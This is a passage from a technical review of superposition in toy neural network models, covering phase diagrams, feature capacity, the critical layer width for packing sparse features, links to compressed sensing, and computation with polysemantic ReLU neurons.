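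Elhage and colleagues describe the boundaries in these diagrams as phase changes, since the best weights jump when the loss of one candidate drops below that of another. The jumps arise partly from comparing only a few fixed candidates. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for networks without a bias. He found that the best weights can move smoothly towards the opposite arrangement as the features become sparser. This explains a blurry patch in the trained diagram near the point where the three regions meet.

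McGrath also found a regime that was missing from the theoretical diagram. When both features are common and important, the best weights are both close to 0.71, with the same sign. Each output is then half the sum of the two features, so the network merges them. The change from merged to opposite weights does appear to be a jump. At some settings the loss has two separate minima, so training can end in the worse one.

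In *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, Gerraty (2023) worked out the equal-importance case, again without a bias. Merging is best above p ≈ 0.58, and opposite directions are best below it. This threshold is close to the 4/7 found above for a different comparison because merging gives the same loss as dropping one feature with the best bias, p/3 − p²/4. For merging, this loss is half the average squared difference between the features. The thresholds differ slightly because Gerraty also optimizes the length of the opposite directions, which turn out slightly longer than 1.

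The missing bias also explains why merging features gives a lower loss than dropping them in these exact solutions. The network cannot output a dropped feature's average without a bias, so dropping a feature adds p/3 to the loss. If the network had a bias, merging and dropping would give the same loss for equally important features.

Several groups reproduced the basic experiments, but the positions of the boundaries in the phase diagrams are specific to this model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, remade the diagrams with other activation functions and found that they looked quite different. Shi and colleagues add that diagrams made by training models show the solutions that training reached, which may not be the best ones.

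### More features in the same few dimensions

With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found three different arrangements as they made the features sparser:

- At p = 1, the two most important features have directions at right angles, and the other three have no direction.
- At p = 0.2, the four most important features form two opposite pairs, and the fifth has no direction.
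- At p = 0.1, all five features have directions, which form a pentagon.

The pentagon has five features, more than the limit of 2m = 4, so some of them interfere positively. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so a feature present alone at full strength gives each of its two neighbours a false reading of about 0.31.

A rough calculation shows how much the bias matters. Suppose all five features are equally important and so rare that two are almost never present together. Storing four and dropping the fifth gives a loss of about 0.33p. A pentagon with directions of length 1 and no bias is only slightly better, at about 0.32p. Adding a bias of −0.12 to every output lowers the loss to about 0.14p, because it removes most of the false readings, though it also makes every genuine reading too small. Networks can reduce the loss further by lengthening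 the directions to make up for the bias, and Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do this.

They also started from five equally important features at p = 0.05, which form a regular pentagon, and changed the frequency of one. When that feature became rarer, the other directions spread towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution switched to two pairs of opposite directions, with the rare feature left out. Gradient descent often got stuck in the wrong arrangement, so they trained each network several times and kept the solution with the lowest loss.

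A larger set of runs used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Elhage and colleagues used the length of wᵢ to tell whether a network had stored feature i (near 1) or dropped it (near 0). To measure overlap, they projected every other feature's direction onto that of feature i and summed the squares. The sum is 0 if feature i has a dimension to itself. If it is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate feature i's direction as strongly as feature i does.

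The linear network stored only the five most important features, and so did the ReLU network at p = 1. As the features became sparser, the ReLU network stored more. The extra features first shared dimensions with the less important of the original five, in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity every feature overlapped with others, and positive interference and negative biases appeared. This fits the limit above, since five dimensions can hold only ten features without positive interference. Runs with 80 features and 20 dimensions gave similar results.

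The two-feature formula explains the order in which features begin to share dimensions. The sixth feature is 0.7 times as important as the fifth, so sharing a dimension is worthwhile for those two when p is below about 0.51. The sixth feature is only 0.17 times as important as the first, so sharing is worthwhile for that pair only when p is below about 0.24.

### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. The error that overlap causes depends on how often two features are present together, which p alone does not determine if the features are correlated. The table below extends the calculation for two equally important features in one dimension. In the last row, the features always appear together, but their strengths are still independent.

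| Relation between features | Opposite directions | One feature dropped | Features merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 |
| Independent | p²/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Always together | p/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss, however frequent they are. For features that always occur together, opposite directions are the worst choice, however rare the features are. At p = 0.1, opposite directions give a loss of 0.033, compared with 0.008 for merging the features. Sparsity therefore favours superposition only if it also makes overlapping features unlikely to occur together.

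Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendencies in trained networks. With two pairs of features in two dimensions, the partners in each pair ended up at right angles if they always occurred together and in opposite directions if they never did. With three correlated pairs in two dimensions, the partners could not all be at right angles, and they lay side by side instead. The interference between them is then positive, so when both are present, each raises the other's reading instead of cancelling it.

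With three correlated pairs, the result also depended on p. When p was below about 0.05, all six features had separate directions, arranged in a hexagon. One pair shared a single direction when p was between 0.05 and 0.15, two pairs did at 0.15 to 0.2, and all three did from about 0.25. For a merged pair, the layer keeps the sum of the two features and loses their difference, as principal component analysis would. When p was above 0.5, the whole solution was equivalent to principal component analysis.

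When features appear in groups, a layer can also avoid overlap within each group while allowing it between groups. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, where all the features in a group appeared together. The directions within each group were nearly at right angles, so the overlap was between features from different groups. If trained models have similar structure, a layer could look free of superposition on inputs from a narrow domain even though it stores more features than it has dimensions.

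Prieto and colleagues show that richer correlations further change how a network arranges its features. They trained networks on 12 features whose correlations form a ring, so that each feature varies together with its neighbours. The linear network kept the leading principal components, which place all 12 features around a circle. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circle. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each feature its own direction.

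A linear network therefore keeps only m features when the features are uncorrelated. When they are correlated, it keeps m components, each of which may combine many features. If the data vary in only m dimensions, these components can rebuild all n features exactly, and interference between features contributes to the correct reconstruction. Prieto and colleagues point out that this solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m, compared with about n when the network stores every feature at full length and filters interference with ReLUs. Weight decay, a common training penalty on the squares of the weights, therefore pushes networks towards the linear solution.

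### Overlap without neurons

All of these results concern the angles between feature directions. They do not determine how many features each coordinate of the hidden layer responds to, because training can rotate the layer without changing anything else. If O is any rotation matrix, replacing W with OW gives

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

The output depends on W only through WᵀW, so the rotated network gives the same output for every input and has the same loss.

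For example, two opposite pairs of features in two dimensions could have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each hidden coordinate then responds to two features. If the directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds to all four.

This model has one output per feature and applies a ReLU to each output, but not to the hidden layer. The hidden layer therefore has no privileged basis, like a word embedding, so it makes no sense to classify its coordinates as monosemantic or polysemantic neurons.

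## Hundreds to thousands of features in layers of different widths

For two or three features, one can list the possible arrangements and calculate the loss of each. This is impractical for hundreds of features, so it helps to have a measure of how much of the layer each feature receives. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If every other direction is at right angles to wᵢ, only the feature's own term remains and Dᵢ = 1. In an opposite pair with directions of length 1, each of the two features adds 1 to the sum, so Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. A feature with no direction has a dimensionality of 0.

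Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, use a quantity that they call capacity:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Multiplying the top and bottom of Dᵢ by ‖wᵢ‖² gives Cᵢ, so the two are equal. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the features' capacities add up to at most m, so it makes sense to call Dᵢ a fraction of a dimension.

A feature's capacity does not determine whether a decoder can read the feature. Two features that share a direction have a capacity of 1/2 each, as do two features in opposite directions, because the formula squares the dot products and so ignores their signs. Shi and colleagues therefore treat capacity as a property of the directions alone, which does not specify the decoder or its accuracy.

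### Plateaus at one and two features per dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained their ReLU-output network on n = 400 equally important features with m = 30 hidden dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. The squared lengths of the features' directions add up to roughly the number of features the network represents. They divided m by this sum to get the average number of dimensions per feature.

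As the features became sparser, this average stayed near 1, and later near 1/2, over wide ranges of p instead of falling steadily. When the average was near 1/2, the network represented about 60 features, arranged in opposite pairs. It probably stayed there because it can represent at most 2m features without positive interference.

When features are common, the network behaves like principal components analysis. If the features are also equally important, every choice of 30 dimensions is equally good. The squared lengths add up to 30 whether 30 features each have their own dimension or all 400 have short, overlapping directions, so the plateau at 1 does not show that 30 features each had their own dimension.

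Plotting Dᵢ for each feature separately revealed more structure. The values clustered at a few fractions, which match regular arrangements of directions:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

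The 30-dimensional layer contained many such arrangements, each in a subspace at right angles to the others, so features interfered only with others in their small group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is partly specific to their toy model. The number of features per dimension was more robust. Doubling m doubled the number of represented features, and n made no difference as long as it was much larger than m.

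### Dedicated, shared and ignored features

Scherlis and colleagues explain why some features get a whole dimension, some a fraction and some none. They treat the m dimensions as a fixed amount of capacity to be divided among the features. If a little more capacity would lower the loss more for feature A than for feature B, moving some from B to A improves the network. At the best allocation, a little more capacity must therefore lower the loss equally for every feature that has a fraction of a dimension.

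The other two outcomes occur because capacity must stay between 0 and 1. The network gives a feature a dedicated dimension if the marginal gain from capacity is still above the common level when the feature's capacity reaches 1. It ignores a feature if that gain is below the common level even at a capacity of 0.

Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the one before, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If each addition helps more, it is better to give one feature full capacity before starting the next, so every feature ends up with a capacity of 0 or 1.

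Scherlis and colleagues worked out the allocation exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, Σ vᵢxᵢ², using m neurons that square their inputs. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected loss is

(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error in the features' own squares, and the second is interference. The kurtosis κ is the average fourth power of a feature, which is 3 for a normal distribution. A rare feature must be strong when present to keep its variance at 1, so sparsity raises κ. For strengths spread evenly around zero, κ = 1.8/p. Sparser features therefore give the first sum more weight relative to interference.

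Returns diminish in this model only when κ is above 3, that is, when p is below 0.6. The network then ignores features with vᵢ below 2λ/(κ − 1), gives each feature with vᵢ above λ its own dimension, and makes the rest share. λ depends on how many dimensions and how many features there are. The table applies these formulas to six features in three dimensions, where five features have importance 1 and the importance of the sixth varies.

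| p | Network ignores the sixth feature if its importance is below | Sixth feature has its own dimension if its importance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.46 |

As features become sparser, they share dimensions over a wider range of importance. The lower limit of this range falls towards zero, so the network eventually represents even very unimportant features. The upper limit never exceeds 2.5, so a feature with importance above 2.5 keeps its own dimension however sparse the features are.

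These limits do not hold in Elhage and colleagues' network. When Scherlis and colleagues trained that network on six features in three dimensions, a feature could share its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The feature's capacity also stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, whereas capacity in the sum-of-squares network changed smoothly.

The difference affects how many features each neuron must represent. Scherlis and colleagues prove that when the capacities add up to exactly m, the features fall into blocks that don't interfere with each other. If the blocks are opposite pairs, the layer can be rotated so that each neuron represents only two features. The sum-of-squares network puts all the features that share neurons into one large block, so each of them affects many neurons however the layer is rotated.

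### Ten thousand features

Guo and colleagues trained the ReLU-output network on n = 10,000 equally important features. Each was present with probability 0.005, so an average of Ē = 50 were present at once. The strength of a present feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. They varied the width m and trained each network for 30,000 steps, starting from random directions of length 1.

In narrow layers, the 10,000 features split into two groups, even though they all had the same statistics. Features in the first group had directions with lengths of order 1, while those in the second had directions of almost zero length. The first group grew as the layer became wider, until it included every feature at a critical width. The fraction of features represented approached 100% smoothly. Guo and colleagues treat networks with 350 or more dimensions as representing all the features. At 350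 dimensions, there are about 29 features per dimension, so the average capacity per feature is at most 0.035.

The networks represented more than m features at every width, so even those that dropped features used superposition. Guo and colleagues explain why a network should represent more than m features. It can always represent one more feature in the direction opposite an existing one. As in the two-feature calculation, this removes an error proportional to p and adds one proportional to p².

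Below the critical width, the loss came mostly from dropped features, so it fell only slowly as the layer became wider. Above the critical width, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m. Guo and colleagues repeated some settings ten times from different random starts and got almost identical results.

### Deriving the critical width

A network drops a feature when representing it would add more error than leaving it out. Guo and colleagues estimate both errors, assuming that the represented features have direction vectors of equal length, spread evenly through the layer.

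If the network drops a feature, the expected squared error equals the feature's variance. A feature's squared strength averages 4/3 when the feature is present, so this error is about 4p/3, or 0.0067, regardless of the layer's width.

If the network represents the feature, the error comes from crosstalk, which is the total interference from the other features present. It can be estimated in four steps:

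1. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the average squared dot product between two directions of length 1 is at least about 1/m. In a variant of the network with all lengths forced to be equal, training reached this minimum.
2. About Ē features contribute to the crosstalk in each reading, so its variance is about (4/3)Ē/m. At m = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.26.
3. On a typical input, 9,950 features are absent, and crosstalk would give about half of them a false positive reading. A negative bias removes most of these. The best bias is roughly √(2 ln(n/Ē)) standard deviations below zero, or 3.3 here. The logarithm appears because there are about n/Ē = 200 features for each one present, so even a small rate of false readings is costly.
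4. As in the pentagon, the bias also lowers genuine readings. Longer directions correct this only on average, so weak features still read too low and strong ones too high.

For these strengths, the remaining error per represented feature, when the network represents all of them, is approximately

(2/3) × (Ē²/(nm)) × ln(n/Ē)

This equals the error from dropping a feature when m is half of Ē ln(n/Ē), or about 132. But that comparison considers each feature on its own. Representing another feature also adds crosstalk to the readings of all the others, so the total error from crosstalk grows with the square of the number of features represented. Adding the last feature therefore costs twice the average, which doubles the critical width:

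m* ≈ Ē ln(n/Ē) = 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265

Scherlis and colleagues use the same marginal reasoning. The factor in front of Ē ln(n/Ē) is 1 for strengths between 0 and 2, and it would differ for other distributions.

The estimate is close to the observed transition, but the factor is not reliable. The derivation assumes that crosstalk is small, but at m = 265 its standard deviation is already about half the average feature strength. The formula also implies that more variable strengths raise the critical width, but in the trained networks they lowered it. The dependence on Ē has better support. When Guo and colleagues trained networks with different values of Ē and divided each critical width by Ē ln(n/Ē), the results were nearly the same.

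The formula implies that the width a layer needs depends much more on how many features are present at once than on how many exist. With Ē fixed at 50, increasing n from 10,000 to a million raises Ē ln(n/Ē) from 265 to 495. Doubling Ē to 100 with n at 10,000 raises it almost as much, to 461.

Above the critical width, packing features causes much less error than dropping some of them. At m = 1,000, the formula gives an average squared error of about 0.0009 per feature for packing. A network that gave 1,000 features their own dimensions and dropped the other 9,000 would have an average error of about 0.006. Packing's advantage shrinks as more features occur together, because the error from crosstalk grows roughly with Ē², while the error from dropping features grows only with Ē.

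Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others while keeping Ē fixed. The network represented the most frequent features first and needed a wider layer to represent the rarest. The loss was still lower than with equal frequencies, because frequent features took up more of the layer and had less crosstalk. Features of real data surely differ in frequency, so a trained model may drop many rare features at widths where the equal-frequency formula predicts that it keeps them all.

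With so many features, the directions looked more like random ones than like the small regular shapes in the 400-feature networks. But they were not entirely random, since in the equal-length variant with wide layers, strong positive crosstalk was less common than a normal distribution would predict. Training had reduced this harmful part of the crosstalk, much as opposite pairs do in small networks.

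### Recovering sparse causes from fewer measurements

The critical width has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a small number of weighted sums. Let x be a list of n numbers of which at most k are nonzero, and let h = Wx be m weighted sums of them. If W is known and suitable, an algorithm can recover x exactly when

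m ≥ C k log(n/k)

for some constant C. Random matrices are suitable with high probability. The hidden layer of the toy model is a set of weighted sums of exactly this kind, with Ē in the role of k.

However, the two results concern different problems. The compressed sensing bound applies to exact recovery of every list with at most k nonzero entries, by an algorithm that can search for the best answer. The critical width of Guo and colleagues is the width at which training stops dropping features, when error is measured as average squared error and the decoder has a single ReLU step. Layers wider than this still make errors, which shrink only gradually as width increases.

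In compressed sensing the decoder is given W, but a population of sparse coding units has to learn the directions from examples of h alone. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the examples determine the directions under two conditions. W must never give the same h for two different lists with at most k nonzero entries, and the examples must cover every possible set of k causes, with enough variety in their strengths. Any dictionary of n basis functions that rebuilds every example exactly, with at most k units active, must then match the true directions, apart from the order and scaling of its units.

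When k = 1, each example is a multiple of one cause's direction, and one active unit must rebuild it, so that unit's basis function must lie along the same line. Two causes cannot share a unit, because their directions would then lie on one line, and W would give the same h for both at suitable strengths. The n causes therefore need n different units.

Hillar and Sommer illustrate the result with 16 × 16 pixel patches of photographs, which they compressed to half as many numbers with a random matrix. The basis functions learned from the compressed data looked like noise, but when they correlated each unit's activity with the original patches, the familiar edge-like patterns appeared. Every coordinate of the compressed layer mixed the causes, yet a wider population that received input from it still had units that matched edges. The work was motivated partly by the brain, where often only a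 small fraction of the neurons in one area send fibres to another.

The theorem shows that only one solution fits, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It also assumes data without noise and as many units as causes, so it does not apply to dictionaries with too few units. One version requires 570 examples for 20 causes that occur two at a time (three for each of the 190 pairs), and more than 10¹³⁶ for 10,000 causes that occur 50 at a time. Experiments with moderate compression suggest that far fewer are enough in practice.

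### Why one ReLU step is a weaker decoder

The toy model's decoder estimates each feature separately, with one dot product, one bias and one ReLU. Sparse optimisation instead looks for a small set of features that together account for h, with the same explaining away as in Olshausen and Field's inference.

Suppose a two-dimensional layer holds three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and only one feature is ever present. When feature 1 is present at full strength, the decoder gives feature 3 a false reading of 0.71. A bias of −0.71 removes this error, but the decoder then misses feature 3 whenever its strength is below 0.71. Searching for the single feature that rebuilds h avoids both mistakes, because the three directions lie on different lines. The layer holds all the information in both cases, so the mistakes come from the decoder.

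With many features, how much this matters depends on which combinations occur. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study when one ReLU step can identify exactly which features are on, if each is either on or off. If features are present at random and their directions are well spread, the step succeeds with high probability when up to roughly m/log n features are on at once. If it must succeed for every possible combination, the limit falls to about √m.

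The gap comes from how crosstalk adds up. Two well-spread directions in m dimensions have a dot product of size about 1/√m. In the worst combination, k of these dot products have the same sign and add up to k/√m, which is as large as a genuine reading once k reaches √m. In a random combination, the signs mostly cancel, leaving crosstalk of about √(k/m). Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the exact worst-case limit for the most evenly spread directions possible. For 10,000 features in 350 dimensions, the limit would be 10 features at once, if directions that evenly spread exist.

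Shi and colleagues compare guarantees for other decoders. Together with those of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, they give the following widths, leaving out constant factors:

| Decoder | Width for k features present out of n | What the decoder recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | about k², up to logarithms | approximate strengths, for every combination |
| One ReLU step, every combination | about k² | which features are on |
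| One ReLU step, random combinations | k log n | which features are on, with high probability |
| Sparse optimisation | k log(n/k) | exact strengths, for every combination |

On typical inputs, a single ReLU step therefore needs a width of about the same order as sparse optimisation does, but it gives weaker guarantees. This helps explain why the critical width of Guo and colleagues resembles the compressed sensing bound even though their decoder is simple.

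In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a million features with 100 present at once, sparse optimisation needs about 920 dimensions and a linear decoder needs about 20,000. A typical language model layer, with 4,096 dimensions, lies between the two. Both calculations assume that the unknown constants equal 1. The linear calculation also uses a formula that Shi and colleagues state only for k up to the order of log n, where k is the number of features present at once and n is the total number of features. Here k is 100, while the natural logarithm of n is about 14.

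A stronger decoder helps only if it has the right directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known feature directions, using combinations of features that had not occurred in training. Iterative sparse inference with the true directions recovered the features almost perfectly, while sparse autoencoders did much worse. Replacing the autoencoders' single-step inference with iterative inference did not close the gap, because many of the directions they had learned were wrong.

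## Narrow layers of ReLU neurons

The hidden layers of the toy models discussed so far have no activation function of their own, so a rotation can change which features each coordinate responds to. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden ReLU gives the layer a privileged basis, so it makes sense to ask whether its neurons are monosemantic.

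The hidden ReLU also stops two features from sharing one neuron by pushing it in opposite directions. If feature 1 has weight 1 and feature 2 has weight −1, feature 2 on its own pushes the neuron below zero, so the ReLU outputs zero and the layer loses feature 2. An opposite pair needs two neurons, with weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which could hold one feature each anyway. To store more features than neurons, the layer has to use patterns of activity across several neurons.

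### From monosemantic to polysemantic neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained this network with ten features and five neurons, making each feature 0.75 times as important as the one before. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the one with the lowest loss, because these small networks were hard to optimize.

| Activation probability p | Features stored | Monosemantic neurons | What the other neurons do |
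|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 and above | 5 | 5 | – |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 | 3 | two neurons hold three features |
| 0.15 | 7 | 2 | three neurons hold five features |
| 0.12 | 7 | 1 | four neurons hold six features |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 8 | 0 | five neurons hold eight features |
| 0.04 and below | 10 | 0 | each feature has its own pair of neurons |

When p is between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features each have their own neuron. The next three share two neurons, with directions proportional to (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). After the ReLU, these three features produce the activity patterns (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which form a binary code.

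Elhage and colleagues found no simple description of the code at p = 0.15. At p between 0.05 and 0.08, one neuron separates important features from unimportant ones. Each important feature also uses three of the other four neurons, and each unimportant feature uses one of them. There are four ways to make each choice, which gives eight features.

Five neurons form ten pairs, so at the lowest values of p every feature can have its own pair. Such a code can work with a simple set of weights, which may differ from the trained ones. Each feature has a weight of 0.71 on its own two neurons and −0.71 on the other three. When one feature is present alone, only its two neurons are active, and its output is exactly right. A feature that shares one of those neurons gets a positive contribution from it and an equal negative one from the other active neuron, so its output is zero. A feature that shares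 neither gets a negative total, which the output ReLU sets to zero.

The code fails when features occur together. If two features with no neuron in common are both present at equal strength, their weights cancel and no neuron is active. This is a reason to expect pair codes only when features are very sparse.

The privileged basis therefore produces one feature per neuron only when features are common. When features are sparser, the basis still affects how the layer represents them, because they correspond to small sets of neurons instead of arbitrary directions. A layer can also contain both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons.

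### Why copying is a poor test of ReLU neurons

Elhage and colleagues point out a serious weakness in this model. Its task is to copy the input, which doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and where possible, training produces a network that doesn't use one. When the hidden neurons have biases, training makes the biases positive, so the ReLU has no effect. Without biases, a network with enough features reproduces the effect of a bias by averaging over many of them. This is one reason they kept the model so small.

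In their view, the hidden ReLU only restricts how the network can encode its input. That claim may be too strong for very sparse features. With m neurons, the pair code above can exactly rebuild every input with one active feature, for up to m(m − 1)/2 features. Without the hidden ReLU, the limit is 2m. Both limits are 10 for five neurons, but for 40 neurons they are 780 and 80. These limits don't show whether training would find such a code in a larger network.

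### Computing absolute values

A better test is a task that needs the hidden ReLU. Elhage and colleagues let feature strengths range from −1 to 1 and trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature. The two layers had separate weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). One neuron is active when x is positive and the other when x is negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution, so each neuron responded to one sign of one feature.

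They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, which is enough to compute 20 absolute values exactly. At p = 1 and p = 0.3, all neurons were monosemantic. A few became slightly polysemantic at p = 0.1. At p = 0.03, a few highly polysemantic neurons represented features of low importance. Such neurons became more common as p fell further, and at p = 0.001 every neuron was highly polysemantic.

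The values of p at which this happened depend on the experimenters' choices. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the 21st had only about 1% of the importance of the first, and the network gained little by representing it. Elhage and colleagues also judged the neurons' polysemanticity by eye, from plots of the weights. In a footnote, they add that losses at different sparsities are not comparable, because changing p changes the task. The runs therefore don't measure how much extra computation sharing allows.

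Many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for its primary feature and 0.2 for several others. If only one feature is present at a time, any activation above 0.2 must come from the primary feature, while weaker activations could come from any of the features. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate the neuron most would conclude that it is monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, where many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at weaker ones.

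### Unequal weights and inhibition

To find out how shared neurons can compute absolute values, Elhage and colleagues examined the weights of a network with only a little superposition. Most of its neurons worked in the usual way, but it also contained two instances of a pattern they call asymmetric superposition.

In this pattern, one neuron represents two features with unequal weights. In one example, its input weights are 2 and −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 and 2. The neuron therefore computes h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2) and adds h/2 to output 1 and 2h to output 2.

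| Feature present | Activity h | Added to output 1 | Added to output 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

With weights of equal size, (1, −1) in and (1, 1) out, each feature would add an error of 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights reduce the error in output 1 to 0.25 but increase the error in output 2 to 4.

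A second neuron corrects the large error by strongly inhibiting output 2 when x₁ is positive. For example, if it computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of −5, then at x₁ = 1 output 2 receives 4 − 5 = −1, which the output ReLU changes to the correct value, zero. An error remains when both features are present. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the shared neuron has an activity of 2.5, so output 2 receives 5 − 5 = 0 instead of 1. The pattern thus replaces a large error that occurs whenever feature 1 is positive with a smaller one that occurs only when both features are present, which is rare if they are sparse.

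The two neurons in this example don't save space, because two dedicated neurons would compute the positive side of x₁ and the negative side of x₂ without error. The inhibiting neuron is therefore worthwhile only if it is also used in other computations.

Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of absolute hidden activations, but this raised the loss. They interpret the penalty as eliminating features below some threshold of importance. In other settings, neurons can still respond to several features even when activity is forced to be sparse.

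### Storing outputs and computing them

The absolute-value network is an example of computation in superposition, in which a layer computes more nonlinear functions than its neurons could compute separately. Computing these functions generally requires many more neurons than storing their results. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound for tasks with on-or-off features. In its main example, each of q outputs is the AND of two input features, so it is on only when both are on.

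The proof counts how many different tasks one network architecture must be able to perform. Suppose the q pairs of inputs are fixed but the outputs can be in any order. There are q! orders, and each needs its own setting of the network's parameters. For almost all orders, the parameters must therefore contain at least log₂(q!) bits, which is roughly q log₂ q when q is large. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If the number of layers and the number of bits per weight are fixed, m must be at least of order √(q log q).

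For a million outputs, log₂(q!) is about 18.5 million bits. A single square matrix of 8-bit weights would need about 1,520 neurons to hold that many bits. Storing which two of a million features are on takes far fewer dimensions, about 26 by the compressed sensing formula k log(n/k) with its constant set to 1.

The bound therefore allows m neurons to compute at most about m²/log m outputs, but the number of sparse features they can store grows exponentially with m. Adler and Shavit show that the bound still holds if the network gives wrong answers on a fixed fraction of the relevant inputs, as long as that fraction is below half.

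They also construct networks that come close to the bound, using about √q log q neurons. When each input affects only a few outputs, the central idea works as follows:

1. Assign each output a small random set of neurons, called its channel. The channels overlap, so each neuron belongs to many of them.
2. Connect both inputs of an AND to all the neurons in its channel with a weight of 1, and give these neurons a bias of −1. If both inputs are on, the neurons have an activity of 1. If only one is on, they stay at zero.
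3. Average the activity over the channel. This dilutes errors from neurons that also belong to other active channels, and a threshold then removes what is left.

Inputs that affect many outputs need a different method. The construction also assumes that at most two inputs are on at once, and the network it needs grows exponentially with that limit. Adler and Shavit report that later work found such channels in small networks trained by gradient descent.

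The neurons in such a network are polysemantic by design. The result is still exact because the correct answer is either 0 or 1, so a threshold can remove the interference completely. A threshold can't do this for absolute values, because there is no gap between the possible answers.

Shi and colleagues stress that the lower bound applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in a family. A network built for one task can be smaller. For example, *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that computes the AND of every pair of n features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it activates when at least two of them are on. Each AND can be read by averaging the neurons that receive both of its inputs.

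If the inputs are already in superposition, this construction needs a width of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the width grows only as the fourth root of the number of outputs. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the list of outputs is fixed in advance. If each input has its own axis, the width grows only as log⁸ n. But Shi and colleagues calculate that log₂⁸ n is about 25 billion for a million features, so the formula isn't useful for estimating the width of networks of practical size.

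Hänni and colleagues also show that all pairwise ANDs can be read from suitable random layers, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. So if a computed feature can be read from a trained layer, that is weak evidence that training created the feature or that later layers use it.

### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

Constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 sparse features. Each neuron in the trained network contributed to several features. The network had a lower loss than the obvious solution, which gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the nonlinear part of the other 50.

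Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation rather than computation in superposition. They suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should, but could not establish this. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of networks that compute ANDs, adds that the experiments of Elhage and colleagues cannot easily distinguish the two either, because the hidden layer in those experiments was smaller than the input.

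Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the lower loss to an unintended part of the task. The network represented its 100 features by fixed random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carried them straight to the output. These directions overlap slightly, so readings from the residual connection contained interference, and the neurons could lower the loss by correcting it. Bhagat and colleagues show that the neurons were in effect trained to produce

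y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M describes the mixing between features. They tested its role in three ways:

- When they set M to zero, networks trained on sparse inputs no longer beat the obvious solution.
- When they trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the obvious solution.
- When they replaced M with random matrices of different sizes, the loss fell as the entries grew, up to a standard deviation of about 0.03.

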